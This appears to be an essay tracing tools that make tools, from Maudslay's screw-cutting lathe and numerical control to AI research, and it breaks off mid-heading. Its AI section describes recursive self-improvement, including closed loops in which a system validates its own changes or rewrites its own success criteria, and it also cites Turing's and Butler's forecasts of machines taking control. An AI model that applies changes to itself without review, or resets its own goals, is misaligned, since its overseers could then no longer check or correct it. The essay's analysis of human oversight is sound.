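# Tools That Make Tools: From Machine Tools to AI, and What Happens to Human Control of Design

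## What it means for a tool to make a tool

People have always made tools with other tools. A Stone Age toolmaker shaped a flint blade by striking it with another stone. Factories now cut lathe parts on lathes, and engineers lay out new computer chips on computers that run on older chips. The latest case is artificial intelligence (AI). According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the company's AI model, Claude, wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, and Anthropic uses Claude to help develop the next Claude. In each case, tools have taken over some of the work and people still do the rest. Whether people still control what gets built depends on which work the tools have taken over.

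In *Creative Evolution* (1907), the French philosopher Henri Bergson suggested *Homo faber*, man the maker, as a more honest name for our species than *Homo sapiens*. He described intelligence as the faculty of making artificial objects, "especially tools to make tools", and contrasted people with animals whose instruments are parts of their bodies. A claw or a sting grows and repairs itself and works very well, but it hardly changes unless the species changes. A manufactured instrument is clumsier and takes effort, but its maker can give it any form for any purpose. Bergson thought this advantage showed only late, once people went on to "construct constructive machinery".

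Saying that a tool makes a tool can mean three different things. The weakest claim is that a person used one tool while making another, as flint workers did. This is true of almost everything people own. A stronger claim is that a machine makes another machine to a human design. For example, a computer-controlled mill can cut the parts of a second mill to dimensions an engineer has already fixed. This removes much of the labour but leaves every design decision with the engineer. The strongest claim is that the machine originates the design. An engineer tells a program what load a bracket must carry and where the bolts go, and the program returns a shape that nobody had drawn.

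People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another. In March 2026, Elon Musk said of his company xAI's Grok models that "every successive model is built by the one before it". The Associated Press repeated the remark in the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (September 2026). "Built by" could have any of the three meanings, and Musk added that full automation had not yet arrived.

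In *Technology's In-Betweeness*, the philosopher Luciano Floridi (2013) sorts technologies by what they stand between. An axe is first-order because it stands between a person and wood. A screwdriver is second-order because it stands between a person and a screw, which is itself a technology. In third-order technology, one possible end point for tools that make tools, the user is a machine too. Barcodes are made for machines to read, and in high-frequency trading computers buy and sell shares faster than any person could follow. People are then at most "on the loop", watching, or out of it altogether and benefiting from the results. Floridi could already conceive of a computational system that needs no human beings to exist and grow.

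But his orders classify technologies by who uses them, not by who designed them. People designed the barcode, the scanner and the database behind them, so a fully third-order system can work without any machine-made ideas. The bracket program, by contrast, originates a design for a human user.

### The four jobs of design

To identify what has passed to a tool, we can divide design into four jobs: setting the goal, proposing the design, making the thing, and checking and approving it. Suppose a couple want bookshelves in an alcove. They set the goal when they say that the shelves must fit a gap 90 centimetres wide, hold 30 kilograms of books each and leave the wall socket free. A carpenter proposes a design in a sketch that gives the thickness of the boards and the number of brackets, then makes the shelves. The couple measure them, load them with books, and either pay or send them back.

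The couple's list of requirements is a specification, a description of what a thing must do rather than how to build it. Loading the shelves is verification, which means checking by test, measurement or proof that a thing meets its specification.

Each job can pass to a tool separately. A computer-controlled saw that cuts boards from the carpenter's sketch takes over only some of the making. A program that turns the couple's measurements into a plan takes over the proposing, and one that calculates how far a loaded board will sag takes over part of the checking. A tool can even take over setting the goal. If a shop's software recommends shelves based on a photograph of the room, the couple may end up approving something they never asked for.

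Real projects divide the labour more finely. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts AI research into six phases, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI: decide, design, build, run, analyse and communicate. Deciding corresponds roughly to setting the goal, building and running to making, and analysing to checking.

In these cases, people control a design when they set the goal, can understand or test what the tool proposes, and can refuse it. They don't have to draw or make anything, and they don't always have to understand the proposal. The couple can load the shelf with books to see whether it holds, even if they know nothing about the stiffness of pine. But a test covers only what someone thought to test. If nobody wrote down that a child might climb the shelves, they can pass every check and still come off the wall. Refusal can also become a formality, as when an inspector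 has the authority to reject any design but must sign off four hundred a day and hardly has time to look at each one.

### Feedback loops and bottlenecks

A feedback loop arises when a better tool helps people make a still better one. A lathe that cuts more accurate screws, for example, supplies the screws for a more accurate lathe. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define such loops as cases in which a system's outputs today become its inputs tomorrow. They add that most technologies arguably have them, and that AI has had them for a long time. So we can infer very little from the presence of a loop alone. Its effect depends on how much each round speeds up the next, and the limit is usually a bottleneck, a step that has not sped up.

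Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, gave the classic argument in *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*. Some computer designers hoped to gain speed by linking many processors. Amdahl pointed out that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs managed data, work that seemed to have to run one step at a time. He thought a special-purpose machine might cut that share in half but was unlikely to cut it to a third of its size. The whole could therefore run at most five to seven times faster, however many processors handled the rest.

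His paper contains no equations. The formula that now bears his name came later, and Saylor Academy, which publishes online courses, gives it in this form:

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Here *p* is the share of the work that a tool speeds up, and *s* is the factor by which it does so. Take a job of 100 hours, and a tool that does 80 of those hours' work ten times faster. The 80 hours shrink to 8, the other 20 stay as they were, and the job takes 28 hours. That is about 3.6 times faster overall, a good deal less than ten. Now make the tool instantaneous. The 20 hours remain, so the job goes 5 times faster, and no improvement to that tool can ever beat this. (It is also Amdahl's lower figure: halve the housekeeping and 20% of the work is left.)

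With the tenfold tool, the untouched 20 hours rise from a fifth of the work to 71% of it. Once a tool is fast, applying it to more of the work saves more time than making it faster. If the tenfold tool covered 90 hours of the work instead of 80, the job would speed up 5.3 times, while an instantaneous tool covering the original 80 would speed it up only 5 times.

The same reasoning applies when the slow part is a person. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) puts AI agents in the place of Amdahl's processors and treats the part of a task that needs fresh human thought as the part that cannot be split up, so adding agents does not speed up that part. The paper acknowledges that its simulations illustrate this but do not prove it. The conclusion rests on the assumption that some of the thinking stays human. Practice inside AI companies gives it some support. At Anthropic, human code review became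 a bottleneck once AI was writing more of the code, and OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of its researchers' effort.

There are two ways around the ceiling. One is to take on a bigger job instead of finishing the same one sooner, as John Gustafson argued in a 1988 reply to Amdahl. With the tenfold tool, the couple's carpenter could spend the saved hours cutting shelves for the neighbours. In AI work, according to *The Novelty Bottleneck*, this means getting through more routine problems in the same time, with no comparable gain on new ones. The other way is for the tool to take on more of the work, which raises *p*. Amdahl's law gives a ceiling for a fixed division of labour and doesn't predict whether the tool will later take on the remaining 20 hours. Amdahl himself granted that computer designers had got past one obstacle after another. Much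 of the disagreement about AI is over whether it will eventually take on the tasks that people still do.

The formula describes a single round. To describe many rounds, Cunningham and colleagues use elasticities, which measure the percentage change in one thing when another changes by 1%. Suppose a technology becomes 1% better, with no extra people or equipment working to improve it. If new improvements then arrive more than 1% faster, growth speeds up on its own. If they arrive exactly 1% faster, growth is steady and exponential. If they arrive less than 1% faster, the growth rate falls unless the supply of outside effort keeps rising. They report that this elasticity is well below 1 in traditional industries, from agriculture to semiconductors.

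When a loop has several steps, its strength is the product of their elasticities, so one weak step can undo a strong one. If one step has an elasticity of 2 and the next has 0.3, the product is 0.6. Because this is below 1, the loop, taken alone, dies down. For AI, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points to physical manufacture as a weak step. Better chips help to train better models, but nobody can speed up a chip factory at will.

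### AI models, AI agents and "recursive self-improvement"

Current AI models are neural networks, which consist of many layers of simple processing units linked by connections of different strengths, called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers train a model by giving it examples and letting an algorithm adjust the weights when the model makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then refines the model, for instance by rewarding outputs that people prefer or that a program can confirm as correct.

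People therefore choose the data and write the training procedure, but the procedure sets the weights, so even in ordinary training a machine does part of the proposing. This matters for control because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood. People must therefore rely on testing, and tests before release do not reliably predict how a model will perform in real use.

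An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using software tools. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, count a model as an agent when it runs in a loop with tools and a memory, but not when someone calls it once. The software around the model, which engineers call scaffolding or a harness, is ordinary code that an agent can edit. Editing it is the most concrete way for an AI system to alter itself.

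"Recursive self-improvement" currently has two very different uses. Loosely, it means any contribution by AI to the next AI. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Associated Press in the Los Angeles Times article that this has gone on for years, because researchers use one generation of models to write code for the next. OpenAI uses the term about as broadly in a job advertisement, *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI*, which describes its Recursive Self-Improvement team as building systems that "accelerate and ultimately conduct" research. Cunningham and colleagues observe that the loosest definition, a technology that contributes to its own improvement, would fit almost any technology since the dawn of humanity.

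Anthropic uses "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in a strict sense, for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and says, "We are not there yet." OpenAI treats RSI as a matter of degree, with "full RSI" at the far end. A headline announcing that recursive self-improvement has begun can therefore be true only in the looser sense.

Improvement is recursive, in the strict sense, when the gains of one cycle add to the capacity for the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that this can happen across a whole research operation of agents, people, automated tests and computers, so no single program has to rewrite its own code. A rising share of AI labour is not enough to show that improvement is recursive.

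A more useful test is who checks the changes. Chen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of loop. In the first, a person reviews each change. In the second, an automatic signal scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide on release. In the third, the closed loop, the system validates and applies its own changes without human review. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers they surveyed, people audit the outcomes. This is good evidence about published research but weaker evidence about the leading companies, because outsiders see only what those companies publish about their practice.

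Chen and colleagues also single out loops in which the system changes the standard that defines an improvement. For the couple with the alcove, such a program would design the shelves, test them, and revise the 30-kilogram requirement along the way, so it would begin to set the goal as well.

In the models of Cunningham and colleagues, fully automated research can still slow down if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if one step of the research process stays slow. An intelligence explosion, a very fast rise in machine ability, is therefore not certain in these models, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set one off.

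## Machine tools that made machine tools, from Maudslay to numerical control

A machine tool, such as a lathe or a milling machine, cuts metal to shape. In the 1790s the feedback loop between machine tools was still weak, because most of the accuracy in a metal part came from the workman's hand. On an ordinary lathe, he held a cutting tool against the spinning workpiece. The tool was hard to hold steady against iron, and mechanics usually made metal screws with chisels and files.

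Today in Science History's *Henry Maudslay* (1916), a chapter from Joseph Wickham Roe's history of the tool builders, describes how Anthony Robinson, a Birmingham workman, made a screw 7 feet long. He wrapped a cylinder in paper marked with slanting lines, pricked the lines through with a punch, and cut away the metal between them with a hammer and chisel. Then he cast a nut of lead and tin around this rough thread, fixed cutters to the nut, and turned it until the cutters had finished the thread. Robinson used a crude screw to guide the tool that made a better one, and Henry Maudslay, a London engineer, built a lathe that did this routinely.

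### How Maudslay's lathe cut a screw

Maudslay (1771–1831) was foreman to the lock-maker Joseph Bramah until Bramah refused to pay him more than 30 shillings a week. His screw-cutting lathe of about 1800 survives. The Science Museum Group's *Henry Maudslay's original screw-cutting lathe, c.1800* describes it as hand-driven and standing on two parallel triangular bars.

A carriage called the slide rest clamps the cutting tool and slides along the bars, so nobody has to hold it. The lead screw, a long threaded rod between the bars, moves the slide rest a fixed distance with every turn. Toothed wheels called change gears connect the lead screw to the spindle that turns the work. To cut a thread, the machinist mounts a plain rod, chooses the gears and sets the tool to cut slightly into the metal. As the plain rod turns, the gears turn the lead screw, and the tool travels along the rod at a constant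 rate, cutting a spiral groove. The machinist then runs the tool back, sets it deeper and cuts again.

The gears fix the spacing of the thread:

$$\text{threads per inch cut} = \text{threads per inch of lead screw} \times \frac{\text{teeth on lead-screw wheel}}{\text{teeth on spindle wheel}}$$

Maudslay's lathe of about 1797 at first needed a different lead screw for every thread spacing. A lathe he built in about 1800 had a lead screw with 30 threads to the inch and 28 change wheels with between 15 and 50 teeth. With equal wheels on the spindle and the lead screw, it cut 30 threads to the inch, the same as the lead screw. With the smallest wheel on the spindle and the largest on the lead screw, it cut 30 × 50/15, or 100 threads to the inch, which matches the finest sample screw displayed with the machine.

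Maudslay combined these existing parts in a lathe solid and accurate enough for daily work in metal. French books had illustrated lead screws since the sixteenth century, and slide rests also existed before his. The instrument maker Jesse Ramsden may have combined all three parts in 1775, though Roe could find no drawing or description of that lathe.

Maudslay's lathe now controlled the path of the tool, but the machinist still chose the gears and the depth of cut. The Science Museum Group's *Model of Henry Maudslay's screw-cutting lathe* describes a version for large screws on which a labourer turned the work at a capstan wheel while the machinist regulated the cut with a graduated handwheel.

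All this first required a lead screw. To make one without copying another screw, Maudslay pressed a crescent-shaped knife, set at a measured angle, against a turning cylinder of wood, tin or brass. The slanted edge drew the cylinder forward while a second tool cut the thread. The Science Museum Group's *Machine-Screw thread making tool, by Henry Maudslay* explains that these soft screws then served as temporary lead screws in the lathe, for cutting permanent ones in harder steel. Using a cruder version of a tool to make a better one is called bootstrapping.

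### How accuracy can exceed that of the tools that produce it

A screw-cutting lathe copies its lead screw, including any errors in the thread. If the lead screw's thread is too widely spaced at one point, every screw cut from it will have the same error. Looseness in the machine adds further errors, so with copying alone, each generation of screws should be worse than the last.

Maudslay got round this partly by making hundreds of screws with the inclined knife and building his first screw-cutting lathe around the best of them. A long nut also helped by averaging out errors in the thread. One of his finest screws was 5 feet long with 50 threads to the inch, and its 12-inch nut gripped 600 threads at once, so a fault in any one of them could hardly shift it. Mechanics could also cancel an error once they had measured it. In 1826 the engineer Bryan Donkin built a lathe with a mechanism that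 compensated for the faults of its own lead screw.

An error has to be found before it can be cancelled. This is difficult with the flat surfaces that the slide rest needs in order to run true, because the obvious test is to lay each one against a surface already known to be flat. The three-plate method needs no such reference. A workman makes three plates, smears one with a little colouring, presses it against another and sees where the colour has rubbed off. He scrapes down those high points and keeps working through all the pairs until every plate fits the other two.

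Two plates would not do, because they can fit each other perfectly while both are wrong. If one bulges in the middle and the other is hollow to match, they touch all over, and more rubbing only improves the match. Now add a third. To fit the hollow plate it must bulge, and then it can't fit the first plate, which bulges too: the two meet in the middle and gape at the edges. In algebra, let *a*, *b* and *c* be the height of each plate's centre relative to its edges, positive for a bulge and negative for a hollow. Two plates fit only if these heights cancel, so three plates that all fit one another must satisfy

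$$a+b=0,\qquad b+c=0,\qquad a+c=0$$

The first two equations make *a* equal to *c*, and the third then makes all three zero. With only the first equation, a bulge in one plate would pass as long as the other plate had a matching hollow. Three plates with the same slight twist, like warped boards, can still fit each other in every pairing, so the workman also has to give one plate a quarter-turn and test again.

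In recollections reprinted by Today in Science History, James Nasmyth, the inventor of the steam hammer, who had worked for Maudslay, said that Maudslay's men made plates in threes, rubbing them together and finishing them with steel scrapers. Nasmyth believed the method was already a very old mechanical "dodge". People usually credit it to Joseph Whitworth, the engineer whose screw threads became a British standard, but he had also worked for Maudslay. Finished plates would float on the thin layer of air between them. Maudslay kept such plates on the benches so that his men could test their work as they went.

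None of the three plates has to be flat at the start, and neither does any tool in the shop. A person makes the plates accurate by comparing them and correcting the errors this reveals. Better screws helped people check work as well as cut it. Maudslay's bench micrometer, which he called the Lord Chancellor, measured lengths with a fine screw, and Nasmyth recalled that it could show differences of a thousandth of an inch. For a long time, people still fell back on eye and hand. Nasmyth remembered Maudslay filing surfaces so flat that checking them against a standard plate revealed no error.

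### From Portsmouth to the American tool builders

The Royal Navy gave Maudslay his first large order. Its ships used wooden pulley blocks to hoist their sails. A large warship had over a thousand, and the Navy bought about 100,000 a year during the Napoleonic Wars, according to the Science Museum Group's *Original coaking machine, installed at Portsmouth*. Marc Isambard Brunel designed a series of machines to make the blocks at Portsmouth dockyard, and Maudslay built them. Each machine performed one operation before the block went on to the next.

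Between 1803 and 1805 the dockyard installed 45 machines of 22 types, driven by two 30-horsepower steam engines. In 1808 the machines made 130,000 blocks. Brunel's biographer Richard Beamish wrote that ten men could now do the work of 110. His comparison covers the men who ran the machines but seems to leave out those who built and repaired them. Chest of Books' *Block Machinery* puts the yearly output at 140,000 blocks and the total cost, including buildings and interest, at about £53,000, which the savings repaid in four years.

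Brunel's patent drawings show wooden frames, and Grace's Guide, a reference work on British industry, notes that they look little like the machines installed in the dockyard. Nasmyth thought Maudslay's hand was visible in every part of those machines. So Maudslay's firm, which built the machines, also did some of the designing, as toolmakers commonly do when a customer's idea has to work in metal.

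The Portsmouth machines made blocks but could not make more block machines. Portsmouth's main contribution to later toolmaking was experience, which people passed on. Whitworth, Nasmyth, Joseph Clement and Richard Roberts all worked in Maudslay's workshop and later became leading toolmakers.

In the United States, firms that specialised in machine tools carried what they learned from one industry to another. The economist Nathan Rosenberg studied these firms and the industries that bought from them in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (1963). Makers of guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars sold different products, but they all had to drill, turn, mill and grind metal, and they ran into similar difficulties. Rosenberg called this technological convergence. If a toolmaker worked out for a gunmaker how to cut hard steel without ruining the cutter, it could sell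 the solution to a bicycle factory that had never faced the problem.

Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT in light of ideas first learned about the machine tool industry*, stresses that many competing toolmakers learned from many customers and together built up a pool of knowledge that no single customer could have paid for. According to Ross Thomson, in *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*, many types of firm, not only specialist toolmakers, invented, made and sold machine tools between 1820 and 1930. On either account, better tools led to still better ones because customers kept bringing the toolmakers new problems.

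### Marx on machines made by machines

Karl Marx, in *Capital Volume One* (1867), argued that large-scale industry "stood on its own feet" only when it began to "construct machines by machines". Until then, he wrote, machinery had depended on craftsmen whose work was close to an art and whose numbers could grow only gradually, which limited how quickly machine production could expand. Some machines were also beyond any craftsman's strength. Nobody could have made the cylinders of large steam engines without steam-driven boring machines.

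In Marx's account, machines could make machines once people had a source of power they could increase at will and keep under control, and a way to produce exact planes, circles and cylinders. He credited the steam engine with the first and Maudslay's slide rest with the second. The slide rest, he wrote, replaced "not some particular tool, but the hand itself". Marx was wrong to call it Maudslay's invention, but he described its function well.

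Marx expected workers to suffer from the change. Machinery made by machinery would be cheaper, which would help it spread into new trades. Once a machine could handle a tool, the worker's skill with it would lose its value, like banknotes that a government has withdrawn. Marx wrote that a craftsman uses his tool, but in a factory the machine uses the worker. He cited the English hand-loom weavers, whose trade died out over several decades while many of them starved. He blamed this on how owners used the machines, not on the machines themselves. He also set apart a small, better-trained group of engineers and mechanics who looked after the machines.

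In his *Economic Manuscripts of 1861-63*, Marx copied out a passage on engineering shops by Andrew Ure, an admirer of the factory system. Ure reported that planing and drilling machines had replaced the "dexterous hands" of filers and drillers, and that self-acting lathes had replaced those of turners.

The old trades shrank, but running the new machines became a skilled trade itself. *Social choice in machine design*, by the historian David Noble (1979), describes the machine shop a century later as still a stronghold of skilled labour. Clamps and guides allowed less skilled operators to repeat a job after a skilled man had set it up, but machinists still chose how fast to run the machine and how deeply to cut. This gave them power over output, which they often deliberately held down. When the sociologist Donald Roy worked in a machine shop in the 1940s, a superintendent told him he wanted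 25 or 30 pieces by eleven o'clock. "What he wants and what he is going to get are two different things," a workmate remarked. The engineer Frederick Taylor had earlier tried to stop machinists from restricting output by moving their knowledge into management's handbooks, with limited success.

### Numerical control: from the drawing to the tape

The idea of driving a machine tool with numbers came from John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan. He used a computer to calculate the positions of holes along the outline of a curved template. His workers drilled the holes and then filed the edge smooth between them. Parsons realised that the same numbers could position the drill. In 1949 he won a contract from the US Air Force, which needed parts with difficult curves for its new aircraft. He passed most of the research to the Servomechanisms Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute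 of Technology (MIT).

In 1952 MIT demonstrated a milling machine that cut metal under the control of a punched paper tape. William Pease (1952) described it in *An Automatic Machine Tool*, an article in Scientific American. He and a colleague named the method numerical control. Someone turns the engineering drawing into a mathematical description of the part, works out the cutter's path, and breaks this path into hundreds or thousands of small movements, which the tape stores as a numerical code. The machine converts the code into electrical signals for its motors, while feedback keeps the cutter on course.

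The slide rest guided the tool, but the machinist still chose the settings and the order of the cuts. With numerical control, a programmer makes those choices and records them on the tape that also guides the tool. The programmer need not be near the machine. A July 1956 article in Modern Machine Shop, an American trade magazine, imagined a tape made at a planning desk in one city, copied by telephone to any place in the world, and used immediately.

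Preparing the tape turned out to be the slow step. Few of the MIT engineers had machining experience, and according to Noble they thought at first that they could easily reproduce a machinist's skill. Graduate students worked out the early programs by hand. MIT's *Automatically Programmed Tools*, part of a 1959 television broadcast, explains that the basic information is on a drawing, and that turning it into commands takes a great deal of calculation.

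The engineers handed the calculation to a computer. In 1956 Douglas Ross of MIT began developing a programming language called APT (Automatically Programmed Tools). The sample program in PLDB's *Automatically Programmed Tool* names the part, sets the units to millimetres, specifies a cutter 20 millimetres across and gives the coordinates of a starting point. APT used such statements to calculate where the cutter had to go, and another program adapted the result to a particular machine. APT was an early relative of the compiler, a program that translates what people write into instructions a machine can run.

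The Air Force and MIT showed APT to the press in February 1959. The Computer History Museum's *What Happened on February 25th* records that a San Francisco newspaper reported a machine that could take instructions in English, "figure out how to make whatever is wanted" and teach other machines to make it. At the demonstration, the machine made an ashtray. People had decided what to make and specified its shape, and APT calculated the cutter's movements. That calculation was a real part of the designing, but a much smaller part than the newspaper suggested.

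### Why managers chose it

In 1946 and 1947 General Electric (GE), the toolmaker Gisholt and a few smaller firms developed record-playback, a rival to numerical control. A machinist made the first part in the usual way while the system recorded the machine's movements on magnetic tape, and the machine then repeated those movements to make copies. The method still relied on the machinist's skill, and it needed no mathematics or programmer. According to Noble, it could hold parts to within a thousandth of an inch, as numerical control could.

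Firms made little use of record-playback. Noble argued that this was partly because managers wanted control of the shop floor, a reason historians had neglected. GE began its automation project soon after a bitter strike in 1946 and kept it secret, and Parsons hid his own system from the union in his shop. A visitor to a demonstration of record-playback objected, "Give us something that will do what we say, not what we do." A GE engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left the machinist in control of speeds, cuts and output, while numerical control shifted that control to management. "And why shouldn't we have it?" he added. At a Connecticut plant, two managers gave Noble several technical reasons why operators couldn't write programs. After he answered each one, they admitted that they didn't want operators to write programs.

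Noble wrote from a Marxist perspective, as the Society for the History of Technology's *David Noble* notes, but his essay includes much of the evidence against a simple version of his thesis. The Air Force wanted complex parts that required a cutter to move along four or five axes at once, and record-playback couldn't make them. Numerical control also promised larger savings on templates and clamps. The Air Force spent at least $62 million on numerical control between 1949 and 1959, and bought more than 100 machines for its suppliers' factories when the only complete one was in the MIT laboratory. The interviews are good evidence that some managers and engineers wanted control, but they don't show how much this mattered compared with Air Force funding and the need to machine complex shapes such as aircraft wings. Numerical control might well have succeeded without that motive.

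Public money also affected who could use the new machines. The Air Force pushed the aircraft industry to adopt APT as its standard programming language. APT was powerful, but it was unreliable in its early years and needed large computers and mathematically trained programmers. Noble says that the standard held back simpler languages for a decade and kept small firms out of military work. Those firms never got to see record-playback, which would have suited them.

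Machinists didn't become button-pushers, whatever managers had hoped. Tools wore down, castings arrived rough and programs contained mistakes, so somebody who understood metal had to stand by and correct the cut. Many firms put unskilled people on the machines but soon changed their minds. In some shops, operators routinely used the override dial to run the machines at 70 or 80% of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130%. Others locked the dials, but then had trouble producing usable parts because operators needed the same dials to correct errors.

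The technology didn't require programming to be separated from machining either. By the late 1970s, newer machines let operators edit the program on the shop floor. Noble compared two plants that used such machines for similar work. At GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, only supervisors and programmers could change a program, and the controls were often locked. At a state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, all the operators were trained in programming and routinely edited the programs, sometimes changing their whole structure. A programmer there told Noble that "the operator knows best". After finishing a batch, the operator pressed a button to produce a corrected tape, which a programmer approved before it went into the library.

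Kongsberg counts against the idea that numerical control inherently takes control from machinists, but it fits Noble's broader view that the outcome depends on who has the power to choose. He called the arrangement unusual even for Norway. The union there was strong and had hired the government's computing centre to study the new systems. One of its shop stewards was assigned to examine every system that management planned to introduce. The comparison between the two plants is also loose, because they were in different countries and differed in much more than who edited the programs.

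B. Kuttner, who ran a computer tooling company in Michigan, thought machinist-programmers were much more common than this. In a 1984 letter to The New York Review of Books about its review of Noble's later book, Forces of Production, he argued that most users of numerical control were small shops that made parts in batches of 50 to 2,000. In these shops, an experienced machinist both planned and supervised the cutting, which Kuttner called the opposite of deskilling. He said he had never seen a shop switch to numerical control successfully without such a person in charge. He accepted that aircraft firms had split programming from machining, but estimated that they had under 10% of the machines.

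The reviewer, James Fallows, disputed the numbers. In a 1983 survey, plants with more than a hundred employees had 60% of the numerically controlled machines. But small shops were increasing their share as prices fell, and Fallows was unconvinced that automation almost inevitably deskills workers. Kuttner was writing from memory about the trade he made his living in, so his letter is weak evidence of how common such shops were. But it suggests that machinists in ordinary American workshops could plan the cutting themselves without the kind of union support machinists had in Norway.

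### Which jobs moved, and to whom

Between 1800 and the 1980s, people continued to set the goals. The Navy decided it wanted blocks, the Air Force decided it wanted wings, and designers still drew the shapes. Machines gradually took over the making. The slide rest and lead screw guided the tool along its path, and the tape later controlled the order and speed of the cuts.

Proposing a design includes planning how to cut the part, and this planning moved mostly from one group of people to another. Machinists lost much of it to programmers, who worked for management, and the computer took over the calculation. In Kuttner's small shops, machinists kept the planning and gained a more powerful tool for it.

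People did the checking throughout, with better instruments over time, but their ability to correct the faults they found changed. At Kongsberg, operators could rewrite the program with a programmer's approval. Operators at Lynn weren't allowed to, and if a program failed on the night shift, when the programmers had gone home, the machine was likely to stand idle until morning.

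## Machines that copy themselves, from Samuel Butler to the RepRap printer

A nineteenth-century lathe could cut the screw for another lathe, but people designed, assembled and checked the second machine. Ada Lovelace wrote in 1843 that a calculating engine could not originate anything. Twenty years later, the English writer Samuel Butler asked whether machines could reproduce.

Butler spent five years in New Zealand as a young man. He read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived in 1859 and wrote several letters about it to a Christchurch newspaper, according to Taylor and Dorin's history of ideas about self-reproducing machines. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter of 13 June 1863 signed "Cellarius", he described machines as a new kingdom of life. He wrote that watches had descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century, and that the small knob under the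 bowl of a tobacco pipe was the remnant of a flat base that had once kept the hot bowl off the table. In his account, people did the selecting by keeping and developing the machines that served them best.

In his letter, Butler wrote that machinery was already helping to make machines, "often after its own kind", but could not do so without people. At one point he said that people would always be needed, but a few lines later he said that machines might eventually develop reproductive organs, since people have an interest in giving them some. He saw more people every day spending their lives tending machinery, and he thought the machines' supremacy was only a matter of time. He called for every machine to be destroyed, and added that if people found this impossible, it proved that their servitude had already begun.

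### The clover, the bee and the spade

Butler's novel Erewhon (1872) describes a country that has done what he urged in the letter. The narrator translates "The Book of the Machines", the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants. It answers the objection that machines cannot reproduce because people have to make them. Red clover cannot set seed unless a bumblebee carries its pollen, yet nobody concludes that clover has no reproductive system. "The humble bee is a part of the reproductive system of the clover," the treatise says. It adds that a machine does not have to produce its own likeness, since a steam engine is more like a city than a single creature, and different machines make its different parts.

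In the treatise, people come to depend on machines by small steps. They adopt each machine because it is useful, and anyone who refuses loses out to those who accept. Eventually they depend on machines so much that the human race would die out within six weeks if every tool and piece of clothing vanished at once.

The comparison with clover shows that something can need help and still reproduce, but it leaves out where the design is kept. The bee can carry pollen without knowing how to build a clover plant, because the plan is in the seed. In 1872 the plan of a steam engine was in drawings and in engineers' heads, so people supplied the design as well as the kind of help a bee gives clover.

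In Butler's *Erewhon*, a second Erewhonian writer replies that machines are extra limbs that people keep outside their bodies. A man digging with a spade, for example, has lengthened his forearm. On this view man is a "machinate mammal", and it makes no more sense to fear a machine than to fear one's own leg. Butler recalled in a later preface that he had first tried out this view in a second newspaper article. In the novel, the Erewhonians reject it and destroy every machine invented in the previous 271 years.

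The reply is right about the spade, since the digger decides where to dig. It is less convincing about a railway or a water supply, which no single user directs and few could do without. But Butler's test of servitude was too severe. People who could not survive losing all their machines may still be able to refuse a new one, and control of design depends on that narrower ability.

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, borrowed Butler's conclusion for a talk on the BBC radio discussion programme The '51 Society. Turing (1951), in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, supposed for the sake of argument that thinking machines were possible. He expected such machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long. They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concluded that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control" in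 the way Erewhon described.

Turing reached this conclusion from the machines' ability to learn rather than, as Butler had, from their ability to breed. Machines that never die and keep learning don't need offspring. His argument is only a few sentences long and doesn't explain how greater intelligence would lead to control. In another BBC talk that year, he allowed that people might keep the machines subservient by switching off the power "at strategic moments".

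### Von Neumann's answer: a description used twice

Butler had left open the question of where a self-copying machine would keep its design. The mathematician John von Neumann took up this problem in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. He started from two observations that seem obvious but contradict each other. Living things produce others like themselves, and over the ages their descendants have become more elaborate. Yet a machine tool is more complicated than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another seems to need a full description of the product as well as rules for building it, which would make each generation of machines simpler than the one before.

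He imagined a machine floating among an endless supply of simple parts, such as girders, switches, "muscles" that contract, and devices that weld or cut. Its memory is a chain of rigid pieces, on which a side piece stands for 1 and a bare joint for 0. Any machine's description can be written on such a chain. The self-copying machine then consists of three units and one chain:

- The constructor, *A*, follows a description and builds whatever it describes.
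- The copier, *B*, duplicates a description without following it, as a photocopier can duplicate a recipe without cooking anything.
- The controller, *C*, switches the other two on in the right order, attaches a description to the new machine and cuts it loose.
- The chain, φ, describes *A*, *B* and *C*.

To reproduce, the controller first has the copier turn the one description into three. The constructor then uses up one of them in building a second set of units. One of the two remaining descriptions goes to the new machine, and the other stays with the old one:

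$$(A+B+C)+\phi \;\longrightarrow\; (A+B+C)+3\phi \;\longrightarrow\; 2\,\big[(A+B+C)+\phi\big]$$

This avoids an apparent regress. A description of the whole machine, including the description, would have to contain a smaller description of itself, which would contain another, and so on for ever. Von Neumann's φ describes only the three units. The new machine gets its own φ from the copier, which reproduces the chain as a string of marks. He chose to copy the description rather than the machine itself because a machine's parts connect in every direction, making it hard to track which ones have been recorded, whereas a chain can be read from one end to the other. Biologists later found that living cells also use their DNA in both ways, as instructions for making proteins and as a text to copy.

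None of the three units can reproduce alone. Von Neumann pointed out that a constructor that builds something from a description doesn't create any complexity, because the description is already as complex as the product.

### What the complexity threshold claims

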